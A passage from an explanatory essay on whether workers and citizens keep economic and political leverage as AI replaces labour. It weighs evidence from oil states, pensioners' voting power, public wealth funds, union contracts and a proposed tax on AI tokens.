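Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026 about how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, managers expected to hire fewer people at every level, with a larger fall for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced staff to supervise the AI. In an experiment within the survey, managers were less willing, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context. That kind of work keeps m low for now, but the managers' answers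 reflect the AI they had used by then.

Even rising wages wouldn't prove that workers are safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

### Governments that don't need workers

Kulveit and colleagues extend the objection from employers to governments. In their account, governments serve people partly because people vote and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. AI could weaken that need even if no AI system tried to seize power. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply may lose to a rival that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from each other.

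AI could also take over much of the work of police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. According to one theory, fear of revolution helped to extend the vote in Britain. If so, AI could remove that source of pressure too.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad government. A government that relies on oil money gains little revenue from educating its people. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies relying on AI revenue would have the same reason to neglect people, and that the effect would be stronger than in oil states, which still need some workers and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30%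 of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

The tax part of this argument fits American history poorly. Most Americans paid no federal income tax when Congress created old-age pensions in 1935, though they did pay federal taxes on goods such as tobacco and petrol. The labour part is harder to test, because no modern state has managed without workers and soldiers.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and their outcomes differ enormously. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can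 Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) claims that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in "abject poverty", which Oman's record makes doubtful.

Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers were generous because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers who make concessions out of fear can withdraw them later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would give rulers less reason to fear revolt.

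Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, however, followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross reanalysed their data and found that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries.

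This evidence is encouraging for established democracies, but it doesn't settle what would happen if AI replaced most workers. Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and about half of employees belong to a union, so Norwegians share in the oil money while still having leverage as workers.

Qatar is a better test of whether people need to be useful as workers to be treated well. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do almost all the work in private companies but can't form unions. Qatari citizens get free health care and well-paid government jobs. If a government looked after people mainly because it needed their labour, the foreigners should do better than the citizens. Drago and Laine could answer that the foreigners do worse because employers can easily replace one migrant with another. But that doesn't explain why the citizens are treated well, which seems to depend more on their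 political position than on their work.

### Votes without work

American pensioners show that people can keep their political influence after they stop working. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security gave older people the money and time to take part in politics, and a shared reason to do so. They became unusually active voters and wrote to Congress in large numbers when their benefits were under threat. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, and the Republican-controlled Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. Two years later Congress raised the full pension age, but only for people aged 45 or younger.

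However, pensioners have advantages that people who lose their jobs to AI might lack. Pensioners paid into the scheme, and most workers expect to benefit from it one day. Poor families got aid under the same 1935 law, but many of them had never paid in, and they voted less. In 1996 Congress ended their guarantee of aid. Pensions also come mainly from taxes on wages, so pensioners still depend on other people's work.

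People without jobs could keep the vote and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI to advise them and draft laws. They also warn that, while governments now depend on citizens for taxes, redistribution could make citizens depend on the government for income. That danger is real, but it is also an argument for making the payments a legal right that officials can't withhold.

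People who lost work to AI might not vote for redistribution. Economic theory suggests they should, but in many rich countries automation has instead increased support for right-wing populist parties, even where welfare benefits were available. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, looked for an explanation in a survey of 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

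About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the money. They were the most in favour of redistribution and of tearing down existing political institutions. The rest cared more about purpose, company or status. Expecting AI to damage jobs in their industry was linked to a larger increase in the belief that the political system is "rigged" among these workers than among those who worked mainly for money. One in five workers would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay to leave.

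These results suggest that many people would feel cheated by a policy that replaced their wages and nothing else. They are weaker evidence of how people would vote, because the survey asked about expectations and most respondents had not lost a job to AI. People who already distrust politics may also be more likely to expect harm from AI.

### Bottlenecks and ownership

Some workers would keep their leverage for longer than others. If AI ran most of a power company but only human technicians could repair its transformers, those technicians as a group would face an m close to zero. They could bargain for high wages, as dockers do.

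But few people would hold such jobs, and people who had lost other work would compete for them, pushing down pay as overcrowding did in hand weaving. A union could limit entry, but that would shut out the people who most needed work. Drago and Laine expect physical work to last longer than office work, but only until robots improve.

Ricardo's letter suggests another answer. If only capitalists could consume, everyone would need to own some capital. If wages fell to almost nothing and a public wealth fund owned a third of all capital, citizens could receive about a third of the income from capital without having jobs.

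However, this ownership depends on the law, and a government could abolish the fund, as Sweden's government did, or spend the returns on something else. Giving shares directly to individuals makes them harder to take back, but people can sell them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many poor people sold theirs for very little.

### Acting before leverage falls

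Workers could also use their current leverage to win lasting protections. Some union contracts already limit m. The dockers' contract bans fully automated terminals, and the actors' contract limits the use of digital replicas during a strike. In the example above, a rule that stopped the employer from running the machine without workers would cut m from 105 to zero and raise the wage at b = 0.5 from 42.5 to 95.

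Such rules can be expensive. If the machine could earn 130 alone, the worker would add only 20 by staying. If the worker could produce 40 in another job, keeping them in the current one would cost the country 20. The rules also fail if customers can buy from a competitor that doesn't have to follow them.

A tax would let employers automate while redistributing some of the gain. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they charge for a model's use. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect 10 cents on each $1 of use. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before losing the incentive to look after people who don't work.

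Their design is weak for this purpose because, to avoid discouraging investment, it would tax only final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else. An accounting firm that replaced its junior staff with AI would pay no tax on that use, although Irwin and colleagues also want to remove the tax advantage employers get from replacing people. A tax on the firm's profits or sales would capture some of the gain.

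Acting early also requires people with leverage to use it before they are harmed themselves. So far the payroll figures show a gap among people starting their careers, who have little bargaining power. Experienced workers have more, but most have not yet had much reason to strike over AI.
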